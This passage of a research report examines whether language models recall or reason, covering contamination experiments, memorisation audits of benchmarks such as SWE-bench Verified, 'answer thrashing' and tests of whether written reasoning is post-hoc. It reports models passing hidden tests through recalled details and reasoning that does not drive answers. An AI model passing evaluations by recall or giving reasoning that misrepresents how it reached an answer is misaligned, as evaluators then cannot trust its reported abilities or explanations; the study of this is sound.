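Models may rely more on templates in open-ended work because no program can reliably recognise a good essay or research idea, which makes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards hard to use there. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. As evidence, they cite their own experiment, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

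The evaluation organisation METR also found that models did worse when they had to use judgement. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still found exponential progress in some abilities, with the clearest gains in fields such as coding.

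Todd replies that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. He cites a benchmark that compares models' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety with experts' ratings. The models have improved steadily for three years, and on that trend they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so developers can use the same training methods on less verifiable tasks, though more slowly. Skills learned on verifiable tasks, he adds, carry over to others. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

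The rejected papers and METR's results are good evidence for the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. They also claim that the gap is growing, but showing this requires measurements at several dates, and a set of rejections in 2026 provides only one. Todd's figures cover several dates but don't refute the claim, because models can improve at both kinds of task while the gap widens. It is also unclear how to compare the two rates of improvement. A rise from none to 16% of Harvey's legal tasks has no obvious equivalent in mathematics, where the measure might be the number of open problems solved.

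Even a widening gap wouldn't show that models recall more in open-ended work. METR's researchers might reject a design because the model copied a standard test that didn't suit their purpose, or because it devised a new one that didn't work. Comparing the rejected designs with published tests would help distinguish the two cases, especially if METR's request required something the standard tests lack.

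## Experiments on models whose training data are known

When a model gives the old answer to an altered problem, an outside tester can only infer that the original was in its training data. A researcher who trains the model, or can search everything it was trained on, can check. The researcher can also compare the model's results on problems from the training data with its results on equally hard new ones, or remove something from the data, retrain the model and see what changes. However, these models are usually much smaller than commercial ones, and their tasks are often artificial.

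### Planting the answers

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on ordinary web text, into which they mixed copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH and their solutions. The number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but at about 100 the scores jumped almost to the maximum. The models wrote out a solution each time, so their answers would have looked properly worked out to a reader. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores dropped back to about zero.

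Models this small could hardly solve competition problems except by recall, so it isn't surprising that they learned nothing more general. The experiment is still a rare look at verbatim recall in isolation, and that recall proved fragile. Temperature controls how randomly the sampling program picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models to as little as a fortieth. A model reciting a solution has to follow the stored text closely, so one unusual token can throw it off.

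### Knights and Knaves

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied larger models, which had some chance of learning to reason. Its puzzles are about people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. A program generates the puzzles, alters them and works out the new answers.

In one such puzzle from *Logic-RL* (2025), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

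Oliver's statement implies that Zoey is a knave, whether he is a knight or a knave. If he is a knight, the statement is true, so Zoey is a knave. If he is a knave, the statement is false, so exactly one of its two halves is true. "Oliver is a knight" is then the false half, so "Zoey is a knave" is true. Since Zoey is lying about Oliver, he must be a knight.

In the altered version, Zoey says that she or Oliver is a knight. Oliver's statement is the same, so Zoey is still a knave. Her new statement is therefore false, so Oliver is a knave too. A model that recalls the original answer will wrongly call Oliver a knight.

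Xie and colleagues define a memorization score, LiMem, as a model's accuracy multiplied by the share of its solved puzzles that it fails after they are altered. If a model solves 160 of 200 puzzles (80%) and then fails the altered versions of 60 of those 160 (37.5%), its score is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30, or 60 out of 200.

A low score doesn't show that a model reasons, because a model that solves almost nothing also scores low. A moderate score can come from inconsistent performance without any memorization. If a model has memorized nothing and solves any puzzle, original or altered, with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which can be as high as 0.25. The researchers knew which puzzles the models had trained on, so they could check for this by comparing the score on those puzzles with the score on new ones.

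The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, training the existing models further, in most cases on 1,000 puzzles of a given size. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorization score reached about 50%, twice what carelessness alone could produce. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models hadn't seen.

Yet the same training made the models better at new puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those they had trained on. In one run, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working. The share of new eight-person puzzles it solved rose from almost none to 52%. Guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, too many for the model to have stored their answers.

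Memorization and generalization even grew together. As Llama3-8B trained, its memorization score on the training puzzles rose, while the share of its solved puzzles that it got wrong after alteration fell. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. A hypothetical model that solves 40% of the puzzles and fails 70% of those after alteration scores 0.28. If it later solves them all and fails half after alteration, it scores 0.50, although its solutions have become more reliable.

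Faulty answer keys can teach a model to repeat a wrong answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the area of a triangle, but training on them can also help a model solve new problems. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it still improved on new ones, which memorizing the answers can't explain. Each answer was wrong about at least one person but usually right about others, so the model may have learned from the correct parts. GPT-4o-mini improved when half or fewer of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

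The models also relied on a template. When the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. Rewording the puzzles in other ways reduced accuracy less than changing their logic.

All this training used supplied answers or worked solutions, whereas reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning. *Logic-RL* found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions quickly raised its memorization score and only slightly improved its results on new puzzles, while reinforcement learning favoured generalization. Xie and colleagues also tested o1 without extra training, and it solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles. None of the 17 other models they tested solved more than 11%.

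### Training from scratch

The pretraining data of Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini may have included Knights and Knaves puzzles from the web. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. Rotating replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before its answer.

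The models were perfect on the pairs of operations they had trained on. The table gives results for new pairs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three pairs | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three pairs | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |

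Rotating APPLE twice gives NCCYR and then APPLE again. The models tended to follow the most similar pair from training, so they correctly wrote NCCYR but then shifted it and answered CCYRN. In the last two rows, following the training pair still gave the right answer. A model asked to shift and then rotate wrote the steps in the wrong order, but the order doesn't affect the final string. This is template recall on a very small scale, and a tester who checked only the answers would have missed it half the time.

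Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to bring the length back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that works only on problems close to the training data.

The current version of the paper partly addresses the concern that small models may not represent large ones. The models trained from scratch now range from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends when the researchers fine-tuned them on the same tasks. The narrow training is a bigger concern than the size of the models. A model that has seen only three combinations of two operations can treat each one as a separate routine, and little in its training requires it to learn that the parts are interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues also found that the model learned the new combination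 quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

Their theorem supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because it allows failure on new problems but doesn't predict it. Under the theorem, a model's average test error is at most the sum of its training error, 2BΔ, and a term that shrinks with more data. B is the largest possible error, and Δ runs from 0, when the test and training problems are distributed identically, to 1, when they don't overlap. Δ is 1 for an entirely new pair of operations, so the limit is at least 2B, which is twice the largest error a model could make.

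Other controlled experiments show models going well beyond their training examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a small transformer that had to follow a chain of links to its end. Reinforcement learning used only problems that needed four steps or fewer, yet the model solved every test problem, including those that needed up to 11.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*: a model that writes its steps can reuse the same one-step skill, so it doesn't need to have seen the whole problem. They prove that the expected error on the full task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps, where the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. In their experiments, models trained with written steps solved longer and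 differently combined tasks, while models trained without them failed. The written steps also had to contain everything the model needed for the next step. Nadgir and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned a small model to solve equations. It did best when it often wrote out the current equation. When it listed only operations, such as "divide both sides by 2", it did no better than a model that answered without reasoning.

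These results are compatible with Zhao's. The guarantee from Liang and colleagues assumes that the steps are familiar and only their combination is new. Its limit on the error is looser when the steps differ from those seen in training. The second shift may be an unfamiliar step for a model that has never seen the instruction "shift, shift", even though it has shifted many strings before. Whether a model composes steps or repeats a routine seems to depend heavily on how varied its training was.

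### Tracing an answer to documents

With a model trained on ordinary text, the researcher can ask which documents made a particular answer more likely. The exact method would be to delete one document, retrain the model and compare, but nobody can do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g(document) describes how the parameters would have to change to make the document's text more likely, and g(answer) does the same for the model's answer. If the two changes point in similar directions, training on the document probably helped to produce the answer. H⁻¹ corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. Even this takes too much computation for a large model, so researchers approximate H.

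Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they chose 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response.

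For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Answers to some of the mathematical steps were in the collection, but the documents containing them ranked lower. The influential documents often showed a procedure rather than the answer. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, they included program code and textbook exercises with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. This was mostly not true for control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation.

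In this report's terms, the models recalled a method and reasoned with it, because the result depended on the numbers in the question. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the most influential documents may have been missing. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant. The researchers also ignored the effects of fine-tuning and used only kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

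A more recent study, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about influence functions themselves. It removed all the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern and trained a second model without them. If the second model lacked that knowledge, the first model must have learned it from those sentences, and influence functions should have ranked them highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they often lacked the fact or pattern. Although the models were small, of the GPT-2 type, the result suggests that a high rank for a page about slopes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the page may share a topic or format with the question without having taught the model the method.

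### Scoring each word of the reasoning

Influence functions score a whole response, but a model may recall one step and work out the next. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced STIM, which scores every token, in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*. They used OLMo 2, a model whose training text anyone can search.

At each token, STIM takes the model's 20 most likely continuations and counts how often each follows the preceding words in the training text. If the model's ranking matches the ranking by frequency, the token gets a high "local" score. A second score uses words from the question, and a third uses words from earlier in the response. In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly answered five. The local score was 0.81 out of a possible 1, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text.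 The score for words in the question was 0.03.

On ordinary school arithmetic problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. One of the three scores has to be highest for every token, so this doesn't mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors. A token can also be both common and correctly calculated, as 4 is after "2 + 2 =". The method is modestly successful at finding mistakes, since the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random.

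On familiar problems, correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones. On problems with unusual numbers, such as long decimals or binary, incorrect steps scored higher. Remembered patterns apparently helped when they fit the problem but led to errors when they didn't. Working step by step could also interfere with useful recall. OLMo 2 capitalized book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 26.7% when it worked step by step.

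### Changing what triggers the reasoning

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that changed the training data, whereas STIM finds correlations. The researchers studied Olmo-3-7B, a later model in the same open series, before it had any reinforcement learning. When they forced its response to begin with a period, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version with reinforcement learning. This was probably because "Okay" opened 83% of the computer-generated examples of reasoning in the training data.

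To test this, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of training and repeated that stage. Accuracy on responses that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay" after this shorter training. Without the edit, "Chicken" had led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. In another run, the researchers also placed "Okay" before ordinary questions in the data. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

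Starting to reason can therefore be a memorized habit, triggered by a word unrelated to the problem. The steps that follow can't all be memorized in the same way, because they have to suit the problem. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65, which suggests that the training mostly made this model more likely to use an ability it already had. Wang and colleagues caution that the longer training of commercial models may add new abilities. They also found no such cue for Llama-3.1-8B.

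Learning to reason does not necessarily make a model less dependent on what it remembers. *MemoReason* compares two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one that writes out its reasoning and one that doesn't. The reasoning version scored 15.0 points higher than the other on questions about real documents and 12.6 points higher when fictitious names replaced the familiar ones, so the advantage of familiar material grew slightly, by 2.4 points.

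### What carries over to commercial models

The percentages in these experiments don't carry over to large commercial models. A hundred copies of a test were enough for Schaeffer's small models, but larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Nobody outside the companies can say how many copies a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would need. Zhao's claim that reasoning fails on problems unlike the training data is also hard to test on such a model, because outsiders don't know what its training data contain. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved a leap-year question that Zhao's paper had used to illustrate faulty reasoning, but that is only one question.

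A model can both memorize answers and learn a working method from the same examples, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to other models. Xie and colleagues observed it in GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, although they controlled only its fine-tuning. A model that has memorized some answers may therefore still be able to reason.

Nearly all of these experiments used puzzles or calculations with one correct answer, where a researcher can tell exactly which step a model got wrong. Their implications for tasks like writing a legal opinion or a market analysis are less clear. Developers of commercial models have the training data and could run similar experiments on professional tasks, at least with smaller versions of their models.

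## Audits of released models for memorised answers

Outsiders can't search the training data of a commercial model, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in its output. They can show the model the beginning of a test question and ask for the rest, hide part of a question and ask for the missing text, or compare the model's solution with the published one.

These methods show what a model can recall, but not whether it recalled it when solving the task. A student who can recite the answer key may still have worked out every answer in the exam. To show that a particular answer came from memory, an auditor needs further evidence, such as a detail in the answer that the model couldn't have got from the question.

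### Completing a question from its opening

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. The test gave a model only the start of a problem and checked whether it could complete the rest, a method Fascendini and colleagues later applied to riddles. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the original, and then reached the correct answer, 7. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question about divisors.

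The table gives the percentage of problems each model completed word for word. The Qwen model here is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training in mathematics.

| Problems | Qwen, 60% shown | Llama, 60% shown | Qwen, 80% shown | Llama, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

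The problems in the last two rows appeared after Qwen2.5's release, so the model can only have guessed their endings. It guessed none correctly when shown the first 60% of each problem, but with 80% shown it completed five of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, probably because contest questions often end in stock phrases. A completion rate therefore means little without the rate for new problems of the same type. By that comparison, Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 are very strong evidence of contamination.

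These completions are weaker evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalled the answers than that it had seen the questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, it answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama, but a model that has reconstructed a question can then solve it in the ordinary way. The question about 2²⁴, for example, only requires counting the divisors of 24 that are greater than 1. However, Wu and colleagues found that some of Qwen's responses contained Python code that the model never ran, which suggests that it had trained on worked solutions as well as questions.

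### Random rewards and newly generated arithmetic

The contamination mattered because other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 even when rewards were random or given for wrong answers. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so either the training was helping Qwen2.5 retrieve answers it had memorized, or the model was already so good at mathematics that almost any training brought the ability out.

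To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no lasting gain. When they reversed the rewards, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed.

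They also explain how random rewards could strengthen a memorized answer. The training method limits how far each round can move a token's probability, in their example to 20% above or below its starting value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so it can move equally far in either direction. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so only the lower limit has an effect. On balance, random rewards then make likely tokens even likelier, including the tokens of an answer the model has memorized.

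Part of the improvement on MATH-500 was due to prompt formatting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when the researchers wrapped each question in the standard chat format, and reinforcement learning mostly brought it back to the score it had without that format.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sets of problems differ in more than contamination. Competition problems require an idea, while the generated ones require long arithmetic. The researchers also had to give partial credit on the arithmetic, since the model almost never matched a long decimal exactly. For example, an answer of 201 earned about half marks when the correct answer was 200. Training on new competition problems with the usual all-or-nothing reward would have been a cleaner test.

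Results from Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 alone are weak evidence that a training method improves reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on uncontaminated problems and with more than one family of models. Correct rewards did improve the model on problems whose answers it had not memorised, so their results don't imply that reinforcement learning only helps models recall answers.

### Filling in a hidden option

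Someone who knows a subject can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but would struggle to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used this to test six models for memorisation of 513 MMLU questions. They hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct and asked it to write the missing text. On average, the models reproduced 14% of the hidden options exactly. In a second test, the researchers hid the longest word in the question itself, and the models supplied it 47% of the time.

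The researchers counted a question as memorised if a model supplied the hidden word or at least half the words of the hidden option, and reported an average of 72.5%. That is almost certainly too high, because they compared the results with random word guessing, and a good reader can often fill a gap from context. If the visible options are 2, 4 and 6, for example, the hidden one may well be 8. As with partial questions, the proper comparison is with questions written after the models' training data ended.

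The results for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, look like the product of a technical fault. R1 never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, yet it partly matched 77% of the options. It also answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, by contrast, it answered 63 of 68 medical exam questions correctly. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the pattern as a distinctive type of memorization. A simpler explanation would be that the scoring program misread R1's long responses.

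Even taken at face value, the figures show how poorly the ability to reproduce a question predicts reliance on it. The tests flagged 73% of the questions for GPT-4o and 70% for Llama 3.3 70B. On about 100 other MMLU questions, the researchers replaced key names with descriptions. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 59%, while Llama's fell from 77% to 63%. (GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have helped it.)

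### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests allow a more detailed comparison, because a solution can be many lines long and programmers can usually write it in several ways. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch works. The original programmers' patches are public, so models may have trained on them.

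OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, published patch and tests, and had it question the three models over 15 turns. GPT-5 could adapt its questions, the models' general instructions and the opening words of their replies based on what had worked so far. After each turn, another model rated how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed, from "none" to "strong". A further judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples it published.

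In one example, the login code in Django, a toolkit for building websites, searched the database even when there was no username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and part of its description as a hint. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the two lines that the programmers had added. Those lines stop the search if either the username or the password is missing, although the hint hadn't mentioned the password.

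OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. The published patch has them after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that step, so its code could reject someone who had entered valid details. The model had recalled the text of the repair without checking where it had to go.

Gemini 3 Flash more clearly recalled an answer. Given only the identifier of a different Django task, which isn't enough to work out the problem or its fix, it described the problem and reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

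The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence. OpenAI chose the models "to exclude reasoning models", so it presumably tested Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking switched off. A model that produces a patch after persistent questioning about its memory won't necessarily produce the same patch when given a bug report and a folder of code.

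### Passing tests that require unstated details

Faults in the tests provided better evidence that memory affected the scores. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, whose name appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who repaired the code correctly but chose another name would fail.

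GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that this setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", that the code it had been given was probably older, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the model knew the release notes for the later version.

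Here the recalled information appears in the model's work on the task, and the task didn't provide it. This is much stronger evidence that the model used what it recalled than a patch extracted by questioning. But the remark doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had memorized the patch. The model recalled a fact about a later version of Django, as a programmer who had used that version might, and still had to write code that fitted the old one.

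If OpenAI is right that 59.4% of the 138 problems (82 of the 500 in the whole test) have serious faults, a model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, which means the model failed only about 20 problems and must have passed at least 62 of the faulty ones. It may have recalled the details that the tests required, or inferred some of them from the style of the surrounding code. The engineers may also have overestimated how hard some of the problems were. Publishing the results for each faulty problem would help to show which explanations are right, especially where the tests require an arbitrary name.

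OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's audit also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

### Anthropic's memorization filter

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic examined solutions that models had written under normal test conditions. A Claude model compared each solution with the published patch and estimated the probability that the solution was memorised. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or the same distinctive comments. Anthropic instructed it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also searched for copied comments.

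Anthropic then removed a problem for every model if any attempt by any model looked memorized, and recalculated the scores. Because no single cut-off is obviously right, it repeated the calculation with cut-offs across the full range of probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of the problems in each of three versions of SWE-bench.

| Test | Mythos Preview, all problems | Opus 4.6, all problems | Lead in percentage points |
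|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

At that cut-off, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the tests. This is good evidence that memorized patches don't explain most of the improvement, but it doesn't show that either model's score is unaffected by memorization. When Anthropic put the suspicious problems back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized solutions to some of the harder problems, which the older models couldn't solve.

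The filter can miss recall, because a model may remember the idea behind a patch but write the code differently. It can also flag a patch that the model didn't need to remember. In one case, Mythos Preview's patch contained the same helper functions as the published one, but the transcript shows the model first deriving, building and testing its own solution. It seemed to "recall" the published version only at the end. An auditor who saw only the patch would conclude that the model had remembered the answer instead of working it out. The transcript suggests that it did both, though the memorised patch might have influenced the earlier steps without appearing in them.

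### Chart questions with new answers

Anthropic used a different method for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It searched its own training data and found most of the questions together with their answers. To find out whether this had raised the scores, staff rewrote 100 questions so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

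Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro, all using extended thinking at a high setting, scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. If they had mainly been recalling answers, they should have scored lower. The rewritten questions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memory, but a large one is unlikely. Mythos Preview's training data, at least, contained the answers, but the model apparently didn't depend on them.

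Anthropic couldn't do the same for MMMU-Pro, which uses images from textbooks, exams and quiz sites. It found many of the images in its training data, but only a few of the questions were easy to rewrite, so it left the test out of the system card.

Anthropic has published less about such checks since then. According to the blog post *incomparable swe bench pro scores*, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 without the suspicious problems, but it published neither the list of those problems nor the recalculated score. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only refers readers to the Mythos Preview card on memorization screening. The July card for Claude Opus 5 gives SWE-bench scores but doesn't describe any screening.

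That card does include tests that make recall less likely. Opus 5 scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch. It also scored 90.8% on 49 mathematics questions based on research papers from June 2026, the month after the model's knowledge cutoff.

### Answer thrashing

In all these audits, outsiders have to infer what happened from matching text or unexpected success. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card gives more direct evidence from a triangle problem, where the model calculated an area of 24 but answered 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing". The model wrote that a demon was causing the slips and that its fingers were possessed. Even in its final response, it correctly derived S = 24 from −½S = −12 just before giving the wrong area.

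The model almost certainly used a stored answer here. Its own calculation contradicts 48, so the number can't have come from the written steps, and training had wrongly rewarded that answer. A tool that describes the model's internal activity in words also produced "the standard answer is 48" when applied while the model was reading the problem.

A single case proves that a stored answer can override a correct calculation in a reasoning model. It also proves that a model can reason correctly and recall an answer in the same response, so finding valid steps doesn't rule out recall. But it can't show how often this happens. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. Anthropic hadn't seen thrashing in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6.

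That percentage counts only responses in which the stored answer visibly conflicts with the calculation. If the answer in the key had been 24, the two would have matched, and the transcript would have looked like an ordinary correct solution. Stored answers could therefore influence many more than 0.01% of responses, but the transcripts can't show whether they do.

Not every such struggle involves a memorized answer. Mythos Preview sometimes got stuck on variable names in code, which led Anthropic to conclude that memorized sequences of text in general can cause thrashing. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 when testing early safeguards that interfered with the model's abilities as it ran. In a transcript from its training, Claude Opus 5 changed its answer to a probability question 30 times, switching between 1/3 and 2/5. Anthropic attributes this to the question having two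 defensible answers.

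## Experiments that remove, shorten or corrupt the written reasoning

When Claude Opus 4.6 calculated a triangle's area as 24 and then answered 48, its written steps didn't determine its answer. Usually the steps and the answer agree, so researchers have to change the steps to find out whether the answer depends on them. They can delete the steps, cut them off partway or insert a mistake, and then ask for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the text that changed.

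An unchanged answer doesn't by itself show recall. A model that still answers 1,228 after a researcher deletes its working for 264 + 964 may have added the numbers in a single pass. If the researcher changes only one step, the model may still give the same answer because another step contains the same information.

A changed answer doesn't rule out recall either. If a model is reciting a solution, as Schaeffer's small models did, cutting the text in half could easily change the answer even though the model never worked it out. These experiments measure how much an answer depends on the text before it. Researchers also need new or altered problems to learn whether the model recalled the answer.

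### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed the tests that many later studies use. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight collections and gathered 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each sample off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the answer stops changing after some point, the reasoning beyond that point is probably post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after reaching its answer.

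The table shows four of the collections. The dependence score is zero if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer, and it is higher when cuts change the answer more often.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
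| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. Answers on LogiQA depended on the reasoning more than those on any other collection except AQuA, but accuracy barely improved because the steps led the model to wrong answers about as often as to right ones.

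Inserting a mistake gave similar results. One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population has at least four. After a second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The correct option, 7.2%, was still available and slightly closer to 6%, so the model was clearly relying on the corrupted text.

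Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy. This is weak evidence against verbatim recall on these questions, because rewording should disrupt a recited solution.

On seven of the eight collections, the 175-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning less than a 13-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues also tested addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Larger models depended on their reasoning less, and all models depended on it less when the sums were easier. This could happen without recall, because a larger model can do more of an easy sum in a single pass.

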